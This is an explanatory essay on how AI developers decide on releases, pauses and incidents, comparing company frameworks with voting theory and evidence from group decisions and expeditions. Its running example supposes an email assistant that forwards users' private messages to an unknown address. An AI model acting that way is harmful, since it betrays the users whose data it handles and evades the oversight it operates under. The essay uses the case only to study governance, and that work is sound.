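# Staff and public votes on safety decisions at AI developers

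## Who decides on release, shutdown and incidents at AI developers today

An AI developer trains AI models and offers them to customers, usually as an app or a service that other firms build into their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the developers of the most capable models. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. OpenAI's chief executive makes the decision with advice from a small expert group. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with one other officer. Both companies have a board of directors above these people. This is hierarchical authority, in which a named person or small body makes the final decision and everyone else at most advises.

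Employees or members of the public could take over some of that authority, most obviously by voting. Whether this would make a decision worse depends a good deal on which decision it is.

### Three decisions about one email assistant

A release decision makes a model available outside the company or to a wider group than before. A decision to stop a model can mean a pause or a shutdown. A pause halts training, testing or use that the developer intends to resume. A shutdown ends the model's operation, whether that is one running job or everything customers use. Incident response is what the developer does from the first sign of harm or unauthorised behaviour until it has contained, reported and explained what happened.

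For example, a company might build an assistant that reads customers' emails and writes and sends the replies. Before launch, the company has weeks of test results and can take another week if it wants. Delay keeps customers waiting and may let a competitor launch first, but the company can usually estimate the harm. It can share most of the evidence with many of its staff and some with outsiders, but it should not widely share a list of the tricks that still fool the assistant. The decision is only partly reversible. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model but not the messages the assistant has already sent. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't withdraw the model either, because anyone with a copy can run it.

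Some months later, at two in the morning, monitoring software flags that the assistant is forwarding private messages to an address nobody recognises. The engineer on duty has minutes. Secrecy hardly comes into it, because there is no time to consult anyone who does not already have access. Halting the assistant is also easy to undo: if the alarm was false, the company switches it back on and has lost a night's service. (Not every system is like this. A hospital that depended on a model at that hour would see the matter differently.)

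When an incident occurs, an AI developer has to find the cause, warn the people affected, notify the authorities where the law requires it and decide how much to publish. Containing the incident takes hours, but explaining it can take weeks. Secrecy matters most before engineers have repaired the fault, because a public description would show attackers how to use it. The company can correct a bad public account later, unlike a leak of private messages or the loss of logs that someone wiped in the rush.

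Voters need a question, evidence, and time to read it and vote. They have that time before a release and in the later weeks of an incident, but not when an engineer has to respond at two in the morning. In that case, any vote would have to be about the rules the engineer acts under or whether to switch the assistant back on.

### What taking part can mean

Consultation is the weakest form of participation, because decision-makers ask for views but can ignore them. One example is OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group that brings outside cybersecurity practitioners together with the company's teams. An advisory vote also counts those views and records the result. The decision-maker must hear the result and may overrule it, but it is harder to quietly overrule four-fifths of one's safety researchers than to ignore a file of comments.

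A stop right lets one person or a small group halt an activity without the agreement of others. The holder can block a release but cannot force one. In a binding vote, the voters make the decision themselves. People may also elect the decision-makers and leave individual cases to them.

This order from weak to strong is rough. Election comes last because the power to replace decision-makers gives influence over everything they do afterwards. But an engineer with the right to stop a system has a great deal of say over the email assistant at two in the morning, when the people who elected the board last spring have none.

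Who votes also matters. In a staff vote, the voters are employees, who can see confidential test results and depend on the company for their income. A public vote could involve a whole country, the users of a product, or a citizens' assembly. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to reflect a population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Shareholders vote according to the shares they hold and the rights the company has attached to them, mostly on directors and company-wide matters and seldom on a particular model. An employee who votes their own shares at a general meeting is casting a shareholder vote rather than a staff vote. This distinction matters at Anthropic, where founders and other employees hold special classes of shares.

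### OpenAI

Two documents cover safety decisions at OpenAI. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Its threshold for harm is lower and includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published this newer framework on 28 May and called the older one the foundation of its approach. Only Appendix B of the older document describes in detail who decides.

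Under that appendix, a release covered by the framework first goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, which also assesses residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release.

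The group cannot block a decision. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. OpenAI states that leadership may also decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. So there is no provision for a binding vote, even among the experts. The group's influence has to come from its expertise and from the requirement that the company document its decision and reasoning.

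The board has formal authority over the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report on an earlier announcement, the committee can also delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria. The board's authority is more useful if it hears of a problem before launch, when a reversal delays the release, because a later reversal cannot recall the emails already sent.

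Appendix B contains a fast track for risks that develop quickly. The company can ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Stopping a single research job takes fewer steps. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new Control Room system cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the instruction can come from either a monitoring system or a researcher. Neither account makes clear whether a researcher may stop a colleague's job as well as their own, which would be close to a stop right.

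OpenAI handles incidents under a separate plan, which it summarises in its newer framework. The company may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, a user complaint, a call from a regulator or journalist, or an employee who escalates it. Response teams then establish the cause and contain the damage, and the company works out whether it has a legal duty to report. The summary does not name an officer who makes the final decision on containment or disclosure, though the internal plan presumably does.

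Appendix B may not describe OpenAI for much longer. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI published its most recent statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), on 18 November, after several pauses and the decision to hold back one model. It describes three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

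The post is vaguer than the appendix about who has authority. In the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, whereas under Appendix B the group reviews every deployment in scope. This could be a real loosening of oversight, or it could reflect that many more steps now need a review, including internal ones that would never have reached the group before. The rewritten framework should clarify this when it is published.

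ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models, as the first independent evaluators to get what OpenAI calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. They will publish findings, but the announcement, as reported, does not give them a part in OpenAI's decisions.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which the company must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

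Internal experts draft the Risk Report. The company collects criticism of it from inside, and usually from trusted outsiders too, then sends the report and feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. Since a Risk Report covers many models and does not come out with each new one, the officer also approves the relevant development and deployment decisions between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on the review that precedes a model's use inside the company.

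The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision afterwards, when the chief executive and the officer must promptly share it with them, along with the report and the internal feedback. However, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report beforehand if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its own models add little to the risk competitors' models already pose. This extra check seems sensible, because a company competing with others will always find that argument attractive, and the people leading it are badly placed to judge it.

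The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Its main power is over the board. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation. If the trust objected to a release, it could replace directors, who could then act against management. That takes time, so it suits a long dispute over direction better than a disagreement about an imminent launch. The board now also has a safety and risk committee, currently with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

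How firmly these commitments bind Anthropic is debatable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of version 3.0, the blogger thezvi counted the veto points for executives, the board and the trust among the policy's few commitments that matter. But he also pointed out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. Changes do need the board's approval in consultation with the trust, which limits the company somewhat, but the procedure involves no one outside that group.

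The policy has little detail on stopping or on incidents. Anthropic can pause development or release whenever it sees fit, and the same two people would presumably decide. The policy has no chapter on incident response and no equivalent of OpenAI's fast track. Anthropic deals with some legal obligations in separate documents, so it may have an incident procedure elsewhere.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, relied on committees in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. If a model had reached one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capability, a corporate governance body had to find the safety argument adequate before the model's general release. The framework gave internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of such bodies. An outsider would have found it harder to tell which person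 would answer for a bad release than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, and the details may have changed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight. A company can meet this standard without giving anyone outside management a say.

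### What staff can do, and who has a vote

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have formal ways to object. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company is implementing it, and OpenAI says it will track these reports and investigate them as appropriate. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This lets employees who oppose a release take the group's advice into account when they object.

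Anthropic's rules are more detailed. Staff may report non-compliance anonymously or by name to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March, Anthropic (2026) posted a revised reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation.

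These channels are for reporting breaches of the rules. Employees are in a weaker position if they believe the company has followed every step and is still about to release something dangerous. At Anthropic, they can make their case in the internal feedback on a Risk Report. This written feedback is advisory, and goes to the chief executive and the officer before they decide and to the board and trust afterwards.

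Staff also have unequal access to information. Until July 2026 the policy required Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some information about risk is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. If all of Anthropic's staff voted on a release, many would do so without seeing some of the evidence.

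They have no such vote. None of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks gives employees a vote, even an advisory one, on a release, a pause or the handling of an incident, and none gives the public one. The votes that do exist come with shares. Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
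| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Limited matters" |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None in general, except where the law requires it |

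Anthropic's continuing co-founders hold a binding vote on how to use the Class F share. Each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The seven include the chief executive and the president, so the arrangement shares power among the founders but with no one else. The vote covers shareholder business, not decisions about individual models.

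Class E shares might give other staff a vote. They carry no economic rights, so an employee would hold them only to vote. NDTV Profit does not specify the limited matters on which those votes count, so it is unclear whether any of them concern safety.

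## How voting rules change the chance of a wrong decision

OpenAI and Anthropic do not put releases to a vote, so they have no record of how often such votes produce wrong decisions. But mathematicians and economists have studied group decisions since the eighteenth century, and many of their findings apply to a panel of safety reviewers or a staff vote.

A decision about a model can be wrong in two ways. In a false release, the company releases or keeps running an unsafe model. In a false stop, it blocks or halts a model that is safe enough. Making it easier to stop a model usually means fewer false releases and more false stops, so the best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be.

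### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the most famous result in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of people, n, vote on it, and each votes correctly with the same probability, p. The majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 voters are right, and the probability of that is

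P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right.

If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. For example, if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time in a group of three, 5.8% in a group of five, and 1.2% in a group of eleven.

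If each voter is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Five people who vote independently and are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. Voters can also be right most of the time overall and still do worse than chance on unsafe models. If 95 of every 100 models are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but never catches an unsafe model. A safety vote therefore needs people who do better than chance on both unsafe and safe models. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes this as a stronger requirement than being right more often than not overall.

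Independence means that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other, but this helps only a little because they may all have read the same misleading test report.

### Five reviewers and one release

Suppose a company asks five reviewers whether its email assistant is safe to release. Each reviewer objects to an unsafe assistant 80% of the time and to a safe one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. These figures are invented for illustration.

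The company could let one reviewer decide, or it could ask all five and block the release after three objections (a majority), two, or one. The one-objection rule gives each reviewer a stop right. An unsafe model gets through only if all five miss the problem, which happens 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). A safe model gets through only if all five approve it, which happens 33% of the time, so the company blocks two-thirds of its safe models.

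To choose between the rules, the company needs to know how common unsafe models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 5% of models are unsafe. The table gives the average loss per model reviewed, counting a false stop as 1 and a false release as either 100 or 2,000.

| Rule | False release, if the model is unsafe | False stop, if the model is safe | Average loss at 100 to 1 | Average loss at 2,000 to 1 |
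|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% | 1.19 | 20.19 |
| Three of five objections block | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.34 | 5.85 |
| Two of five objections block | 0.7% | 26% | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| One of five objections blocks | 0.03% | 67% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| The company never releases anything | 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the two-objection rule at 100 to 1, the loss is 5% × 0.7% × 100 for false releases plus 95% × 26% × 1 for false stops, or 0.28, the lowest figure in its column. At 2,000 to 1, a single objection should be enough to stop a release. Even at 100 to 1, a lone reviewer does worse than a company that never releases anything. This is partly because the reviewer's error rate in the example is high, but it also shows how much a second opinion can help when mistakes are serious.

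The best threshold depends on how much worse a false release is than a false stop. Before the review, the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 19. An objection is four times as likely if the model is unsafe (80% against 20%), so each objection multiplies these odds by four and each approval divides them by four. After two objections and three approvals, the odds are 1 to 76, so the company should stop the model if a false release is more than 76 times as bad as a false stop. After one objection and four approvals, the odds are 1 to 1,216, so a single objection should be enough to stop the model only if the ratio is above 1,216 to 1. A simple majority is the best rule between about 5 to 1 and 76 to 1. Above roughly 19,500 to 1, the company should not release the model even if all five reviewers approve, because five reviewers of this accuracy cannot lower the odds enough.

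In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations more generally by comparing hierarchies with polyarchies, which are decentralised systems. In the simplest version, a project in a hierarchy needs approval from two people in turn, while in a polyarchy either of them can approve it. With reviewers like those above, the hierarchy would release 4% of unsafe models and block 36% of safe ones, while the polyarchy would release 36% of unsafe models and block 4% of safe ones. Which structure is better depends on which mistake does more harm.

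A hierarchy in this sense is a chain of approvals, which is different from hierarchical authority. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly has such a chain, because OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's policy does not specify how to resolve disagreements between its two decision-makers.

Larger panels also take more expert time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and worked out the best size for a committee together with the level of consensus it should require. A few more days of expert time are probably worth it for a release decision, but not during an incident.

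This arithmetic applies to advisory votes as well as binding ones. A chief executive who sees the number of objections can apply the two-objection rule, or any other, and do just as well as a panel with the power to block. A binding rule adds protection against a chief executive who ignores the count, or who privately considers a false release much less serious than everyone else does. An advisory panel has to report the count, because "the panel supports release" could mean five approvals or three, and in this example the odds that the model is unsafe are 256 times higher with three.

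### When everyone misses the same thing

All these figures apply only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the company tested the assistant only on English emails, and that it leaks private messages when it handles Portuguese ones. Because all five reviewers study the same test results, they all miss the leak and approve the assistant.

If there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model falls into a blind spot like this, a majority releases it about 15% of the time (10% from the blind spot, plus 5.8% of the remaining 90%). The two-objection rule gives 10.6%, and the one-objection rule just over 10%. Adding reviewers could not bring the chance below 10%, because the extra reviewers would miss the problem too. This is a correlated error, a mistake that many voters share because they rely on the same evidence or have the same interests.

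Shared evidence is only one source of such errors. People who trained in the same methods, use the same concepts or work under the same distractions also tend to overlook the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared causes are so common that Condorcet's conclusion that very large groups become infallible should be rejected. In a more realistic version of the theorem, due to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, voters usually do better than chance but do worse than chance when the evidence is misleading. Larger groups still do better on average, but their reliability approaches a limit set by how often the evidence supports the right answer. When the evidence is misleading, adding voters makes a wrong decision more likely.

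A blind spot can also change which decision is best. With the 10% blind spot, refusing every model is at least as good as any voting rule for these five reviewers once a false release is more than about 132 times as bad as a false stop. Without the blind spot, the threshold is 19,500 times as bad.

The company would gain more from different evidence than from more voters. Suppose it keeps the two-objection rule and adds a sixth reviewer who runs separate tests, has the same error rates, does not share the blind spot and can stop the release alone. At 100 to 1, the average loss falls from 0.78 to 0.50. Under majority rule, adding voters who share the blind spot could not bring the loss below 0.50, however many were added. This seems a good argument for giving some formal weight to outsiders, such as the evaluators who now have deep access to OpenAI's models, provided that they run their own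 tests. It is a weaker argument for a ballot of several thousand employees, who would mostly be reading the same summary and whose jobs depend on the same company.

### When one person is enough

Under the opposite of a stop right, any one person can go ahead, which makes the release of an unsafe model more likely. If approval from any one of the five reviewers were enough, the company would release 67% of unsafe models. This arrangement can arise by accident, for instance if five people each hold a copy of a model's weights and any of them could publish it, though no company would adopt it as a rule.

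Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it harmless for it to happen.

In a model of the unilateralist's curse, several people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if their estimate is positive. They all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are random and not biased towards optimism. Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to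 overestimate the action's value. This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Bostrom and colleagues treated vetoes as the same problem in reverse. If each of several people can block a good project, the most pessimistic one decides. The 67% rate of false stops in the table is an example. Stop rights are still worth having at 2,000 to 1, but a company should expect more false stops as it gives the right to more people, even if everyone uses it in good faith.

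When several people can each act alone, they can reduce the chance of a wrong decision in several ways. They can share their evidence, although this takes time and is risky if the evidence is dangerous. Each can also demand a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only on an estimate above 1, whereas any estimate above zero would be enough if only one person could act. Or they can agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues considered a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person decides, and found that even this removed much of the loss, because the tallest person is no more likely than the others to be too optimistic. A majority vote did better still and came close to the result for someone who knew the true value.

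Hierarchical authority is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. If only the chief executive can release a model, the most optimistic employee can't release it alone. But the company then depends on one person's judgement and biases, as it would if the tallest person decided. A majority vote gives better protection against one person's errors and biases.

A vote inside one company does not bind other companies. Suppose five developers each have a majority panel with a 5.8% rate of false release, and each is considering an equally dangerous model. If their errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one developer releases its model. Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point that if everyone defers to national law, the most permissive country decides. Sometimes a whole field can agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they halted research on recombinant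 DNA until a conference the following year could settle safety guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged a serious weakness in their argument for deferring to the group, which is that many people who acted alone against the views of their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* used this concession against the paper. The paper had already answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could have done some good in societies that were otherwise too deferential. This answer seems fair, but nobody has counted the successes and failures. For an AI developer, an employee publishing a model's weights is also very different from one telling a regulator about a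 failed test, because published weights cannot be recalled, while a regulator can investigate the complaint and find it mistaken.

### When voters think about each other's votes

So far, the reviewers have voted only on what they found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modeled jurors who also consider when their vote would change the verdict. In their model, requiring a unanimous verdict, which is supposed to protect innocent defendants, can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

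The same reasoning applies to the one-objection rule, which requires unanimous approval. Suppose one reviewer has found a warning sign. Her objection changes the result only if the other four approve. But if four competent colleagues found nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are only 1 to 1,216. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, she would do better not to object.

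Her colleagues can reason the same way. If they all do, nobody ever objects and the review is worthless. That would not last, because approval from people who never object should not reassure her. In the example, the reviewers reach an equilibrium in which each one who finds a warning sign objects about 75% of the time. The company then releases 1.0% of unsafe models and blocks 56% of safe ones. The two-objection rule lowers those rates to 0.7% and 26%. It also gives reviewers no reason to hide what they found, because an objection changes the outcome only when exactly one colleague has also objected, and the odds that the model is unsafe are then high enough to justify stopping the release. In this example, at least, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is also the one that gives reviewers reason to vote honestly.

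*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports a laboratory test in which groups of three or six people faced a problem like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly matched the theory, but the groups' decisions matched it less well.

Safety reviewers probably would not go this far. The calculation is difficult, and people often want to give their honest opinion whatever its effect. Discussion before the vote also brings warning signs into the open. Reviewers who kept quiet about a warning sign would have to justify their silence if the model later caused harm, especially if the company records individual votes. Still, a reviewer might let a small worry go by assuming that the others would have noticed any problem. A company could guard against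 this by asking reviewers to write down what they found before they know what anyone else thinks.

### What happened when groups decided together

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether groups make better decisions than individuals and whether they take longer to make them. Alan Blinder had come to see committees as slow to act while he was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

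In the first experiment, 100 students, mostly from Princeton, played a guessing game in 20 sessions of five. An electronic urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, it changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to work out which. A correct guess earned 60 points, and players lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. They played some rounds alone and others as a group of five, which decided sometimes by majority rule and sometimes by unanimity. Group members could talk as much as they liked.

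In the second experiment, groups of five students managed a simulated economy. They set the interest rate and tried to keep unemployment and inflation near their targets after a shock they could not see directly.

| | Individuals | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score out of 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn: wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Urn: draws between the change and the guess | 6.40 | 6.60 |
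| Economy: average score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Economy: first move in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Economy: periods between the shock and the first move | 2.45 | 2.30 |

Groups were more accurate in both experiments, and the differences in speed were not statistically significant. Majority rule and unanimity gave almost the same accuracy. The students seldom stayed divided for long. Once three or four agreed, the rest usually joined them immediately.

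Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much information people needed before they acted. They did not time the decisions, but were "quite certain" that the groups took longer by the clock. An extra hour of discussion hardly matters for a central bank, which waits months for new data, or for most releases. It would matter a great deal to the engineer who has to decide at two in the morning whether to halt the email assistant.

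The gains were also much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would imply. If five people are each wrong 15.7% of the time and err independently, their majority should be wrong about 3% of the time. The groups in the urn game were wrong 10.7% of the time. One likely reason is that all five members watched the same draws. They could correct each other's reading of the evidence, but any misleading draws were misleading for everyone. Part of the groups' advantage also came from early rounds, when players were still learning. Without the first ten rounds of each kind of play, it fell from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

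In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan repeated the economy experiment with 252 Berkeley students. Groups again scored higher than individuals, 86.6 to 81.1, and needed no more data. This time the groups had four or eight members. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points higher than groups of four, or 1.3 points higher after adjusting for members' ability. Neither difference was clearly significant, so doubling the size of a panel may achieve little.

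Half of the groups also had a leader, the student who had scored highest when playing alone. The leader announced the group's decision, broke ties and earned double the reward. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without. This counts slightly against the idea that a group needs someone in charge, but we can infer little from it about a chief executive. The leaders could not overrule the others, and they had no deputies to organise or crisis to manage. The students also knew exactly how the experimenters would score them, whereas a company may not find out for months whether a release was a mistake, and may never learn that a model it blocked was safe.

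### Discussion, expertise and values

Condorcet's voters never speak to each other, but the students did, and reviewers would too. Discussion makes votes less independent because voters end up with similar information, but it also lets the one person who tested the assistant in Portuguese share the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves judgement, though it can also spread misleading evidence or let one confident speaker sway the group. Very large groups may lose some of the benefit, because discussion becomes harder and each member feels less responsible for the result. This is a problem for a vote of all staff, unless they first discuss the question in smaller groups.

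Unequal expertise is a stronger argument for leaving some decisions to a few people. Suppose one specialist is right 95% of the time and four colleagues are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The specialist alone is wrong 5% of the time, but a majority vote of all five is wrong about 20% of the time, because the colleagues often outvote the specialist. The specialist should get more weight, and in this case all of it, because the specialist's opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 19, while the four colleagues shift them by a factor of only about 5 even when they all agree. Matching the specialist's accuracy would take a majority vote among about 65 independent colleagues.

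That argument only works if the company knows who the specialist is. In the urn game, Blinder and Morgan found no reliable evidence that some players were better than others, and in the economy game the evidence was weak. A group's score was also only weakly related to its best member's score. Safety reviews need more specialised knowledge than these games, so differences in skill among reviewers are likely to be larger. But seniority is a poor measure of that skill, and the chief executive may not be the best judge of a particular test.

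People can also be expert on different parts of a question. Suppose a release is safe only if the safeguards resist attack and the tests cover the main dangers. One reviewer accepts both claims, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. If they vote on the release as a whole, it fails by two to one. If they vote on each claim separately, both pass by two to one and the release goes ahead. Voting on separate claims makes sense if the reviewers judge those better than the overall question. It is riskier if, as here, one mistaken claim is enough to cause harm.

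Values are harder to fit into these models because the theorem needs an answer that is correct whoever votes. Whether the assistant leaks private messages is a question of fact, but how many delayed launches are worth accepting to prevent one leak is largely a question of values. The example chose a ratio of 100 to 1. After two objections and three approvals, two reviewers could agree that the odds of an unsafe model are 1 to 76. If one thinks a false release is 50 times as bad as a false stop and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad, the first should vote for release and the second against. More testing might change the odds, but it would not change either reviewer's ratio.

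Estimating how likely harm is and deciding how much risk to accept may also need different voters. Bostrom and colleagues raised this possibility with a case in which two of the three people able to carry out a project favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They left open whether the vote should go to those able to act, those competent to judge or everyone affected. A developer could ask its specialists how likely harm is, and ask a wider group how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. If it only asks people whether to release the model, it cannot tell whether those who object have found a fault or are less willing to accept the risk.

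## What other high-stakes organisations show about hierarchy

Voting rules combine judgements that people have already formed. In an organisation, somebody also has to notice the problem, tell whoever decides, and carry out the decision. Climbing expeditions, warship crews, space agencies and airlines have long experience of this, usually with one person in command, and researchers and accident investigators have recorded a good deal of it.

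### The arguments for and against one person in charge

Speed is the most obvious advantage of hierarchy. One person can give an order in seconds, while a group has to assemble, hear the facts and agree.

A single commander also produces a single plan, and a mediocre plan that everyone follows can work better than several good ones. Suppose two engineers respond to a fault in the email assistant. One restarts a server to stop the leak while the other is still copying its logs to find the cause. Each action is sensible on its own, but the restart destroys the evidence.

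Hierarchy also makes responsibility clearer. When a named executive accepts the residual risk, a regulator or a court knows whom to question, whereas no one person has to answer for the result of a secret ballot of several hundred employees. Fewer people also need to see dangerous information, such as the list of tricks that still fool the assistant, so fewer can leak it.

On the other hand, the person at the top depends on others for information. Suppose an engineer finds a fault, three managers in turn decide whether to pass the warning up, and each does so 80% of the time. The chief executive then hears of about 51% of the faults. A separate chain of the same kind, running alongside, would raise that to 76%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the managers decide independently.)

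Warnings can get lost on the way up a hierarchy even when every manager is honest. Managers have to filter the many small concerns they receive, because an executive couldn't read them all properly. But managers are also responsible for meeting deadlines, so they are more likely to drop warnings that would cause delays. The warnings they pass on also lose detail. An engineer's finding that the assistant leaked messages in 3 of 40 Portuguese tests can become, two levels up, a line about continuing multilingual work, which gives an executive no reason to ask about the leaks.

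The incentives of whoever decides also matter. A chief executive whose reputation or funding depends on a launch date may accept a risk that others would refuse, and a group whose members all hold shares in the same company may do the same.

### Summits and deaths in the Himalayas

Mountaineering expeditions are useful for examining both sides of the argument because they have leaders, a clear goal and a clear measure of failure. In 2015, Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky published a study comparing Himalayan expeditions by how much the culture of their home country values hierarchy. The sample was 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions, according to the business school INSEAD, and the expeditions took place between 1905 and 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. On expeditions from more hierarchical countries, more climbers reached the summit and more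 died.

The researchers also questioned expert climbers from 27 countries. The climbers expected a hierarchical culture to improve a team's coordination but reduce psychological safety, which is people's confidence that they can speak up without suffering for it. Roberto (2015) found a similar problem in the Everest expeditions of May 1996, in which several people died. Climbers did not voice their doubts about the plans, each other's health or conditions on the mountain. Roberto attributed this silence partly to differences in status and concluded that it contributed to the disaster.

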